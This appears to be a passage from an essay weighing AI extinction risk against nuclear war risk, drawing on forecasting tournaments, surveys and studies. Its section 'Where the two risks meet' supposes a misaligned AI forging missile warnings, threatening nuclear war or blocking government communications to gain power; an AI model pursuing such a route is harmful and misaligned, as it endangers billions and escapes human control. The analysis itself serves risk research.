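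Which risk is worse therefore depends partly on how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10 per cent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, or 820 million. The superforecasters' figures then imply similar average death tolls, 38 million from nuclear weapons and 46 million from AI. If such catastrophes killed half of humanity instead, the average would be higher for nuclear weapons, at 167 million compared with 103 million for AI. The specialists' figures make AI about three times as deadly as nuclear weapons if such catastrophes kill 10 per cent.

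Those sums count only people alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war which kills everyone would be far worse than one which kills 99 per cent, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Someone who accepts this will care mostly about the extinction rows of the table, where AI looks between five and six times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and about Ord's broader measure, on which it is 100 times as dangerous.

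The nuclear figures cover every cause of war, including deliberate attack, so computer error and intrusion account for only part of them. The most defensible range for those two causes is a yearly risk of 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, which adds up to between 0.7 and 20 per cent by 2100. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' 4 per cent for all causes, unless most such wars would kill less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. That is possible, because even in the modelled war with 4,400 warheads, the explosions would kill fewer than half of the 820 million people needed to reach that threshold. The rest would have to die of hunger or other after-effects, so the forecasts depend heavily on the same dispute about soot.

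Many AI researchers give higher figures for AI than the superforecasters did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2023 survey found a median of 5 per cent for human extinction or something like it, or 10 per cent with one version of the question. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median was 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but people who expect a disaster are more likely to join such a field. In September 2026, Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Axios lists other estimates, ranging from that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gives a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, to that of the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99.99 per cent. LeCun, by contrast, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a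 nuclear Holocaust".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and says that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Some evidence supports him. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their answers fell by about six orders of magnitude. Experts are probably less easily swayed by the form of a question, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

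The tournament's experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

So far, the superforecasters' predictions about AI have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. Across all the questions, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the specialists, but both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

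Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Underestimating AI's hacking ability could lead people to underestimate the risk of intrusions into nuclear systems.

Faster progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, but perhaps not by much. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that machines able to replace human labour arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what such machines would do, and we can infer little about that from a good record of predicting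 benchmark scores.

A reasonable adjustment would raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI to 1 per cent or somewhat more. That is over ten times their estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons, but still far below the estimates of many AI safety researchers.

### Where the two risks meet

A misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses as a human intruder, and for both, the most plausible way to start a nuclear war would be to forge a warning. Participants in the tournament listed nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains among the ways an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

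Few human attackers have both the means and a motive to forge a warning, which is one reason to think it unlikely. That reason might not apply to a machine, which might not fear retaliation if it had no cities to lose. But the machine would still need electricity, chips and people to maintain its computers, and a nuclear war would destroy much of what kept it running. Vermeer's condition that the machine must be able to carry on without humans is hard to meet, and until then, starting a nuclear war would be a very risky way for it to gain power. Threatening a nuclear war or blocking the communications governments would need to respond might suit it better.

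Competition over AI could also lead to a nuclear crisis before anyone built a superintelligence. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres, and the rival might retaliate. RAND researchers who examined six ways AI could cause a major war concluded in November 2025 that it probably would not do so directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Their argument is sensible for ordinary disputes, but less convincing if one side believes that losing the AI race means permanently losing its independence.

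Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared two military uses of AI that might kill at least a million people across several regions. They judged swarms of armed drones unlikely to do so in the near term, because existing weapons can kill on that scale more cheaply. They were considerably more worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons, because AI would only have to set off weapons that already exist. They were writing about present and near-future systems, so this danger does not depend on the argument about superintelligence.

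Securing nuclear systems reduces both risks, but it does less against superintelligence. A warning network that no intruder can corrupt, and a president who won't launch on sensor reports alone, would remove most of the danger from faulty chips and human hackers. A superintelligence that couldn't trigger a launch in these ways could try something else, such as spreading a disease, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is the main threat will see nuclear safeguards as useful but far from sufficient.

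### Whether one worry distracts from the other

Bundy thinks concern about the "very remote threat" of superhuman machines hides the real threat from machines that are not clever enough. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who similarly complain that such concern draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Attention is limited, and legislators who spend a year on one AI bill may not get round to another.

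Governments' promises of human control give some support to Bundy's complaint, because they mostly address automated launches, the danger closest to science fiction, rather than mistaken warnings. But it is hard to show that fear of superintelligence caused this omission. Governments may have focused on launch decisions simply because these are easy to describe and nobody wanted to automate them.

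Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in 2025, in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. The tournament results are consistent with this, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons. Neither result is strong evidence about governments or charities, which have to divide fixed budgets. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about harms such as bias and misinformation, not missile warnings.

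Worry about AI has sometimes drawn attention to old nuclear problems. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative responded to AI by calling for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear state, and such reviews would also uncover faults unrelated to AI. But worry about either risk can distract from the other. Somebody who took Bundy's advice in 2017 and ignored superintelligence would have lost years in which AI advanced much faster than Bundy expected.

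The tournament's participants would have funded work on both risks. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI risk was more underfunded at the time. They gave those answers in 2022, and spending on both has changed since.

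Specialisation may be a bigger problem than distraction. Maas and colleagues found that researchers on global catastrophes had paid little attention to military uses of AI. Those who studied AI mostly focused on future systems built by companies, and those who studied nuclear weapons were often looking for lessons on governing AI. Few were examining what a present-day program might do inside a missile-warning centre.
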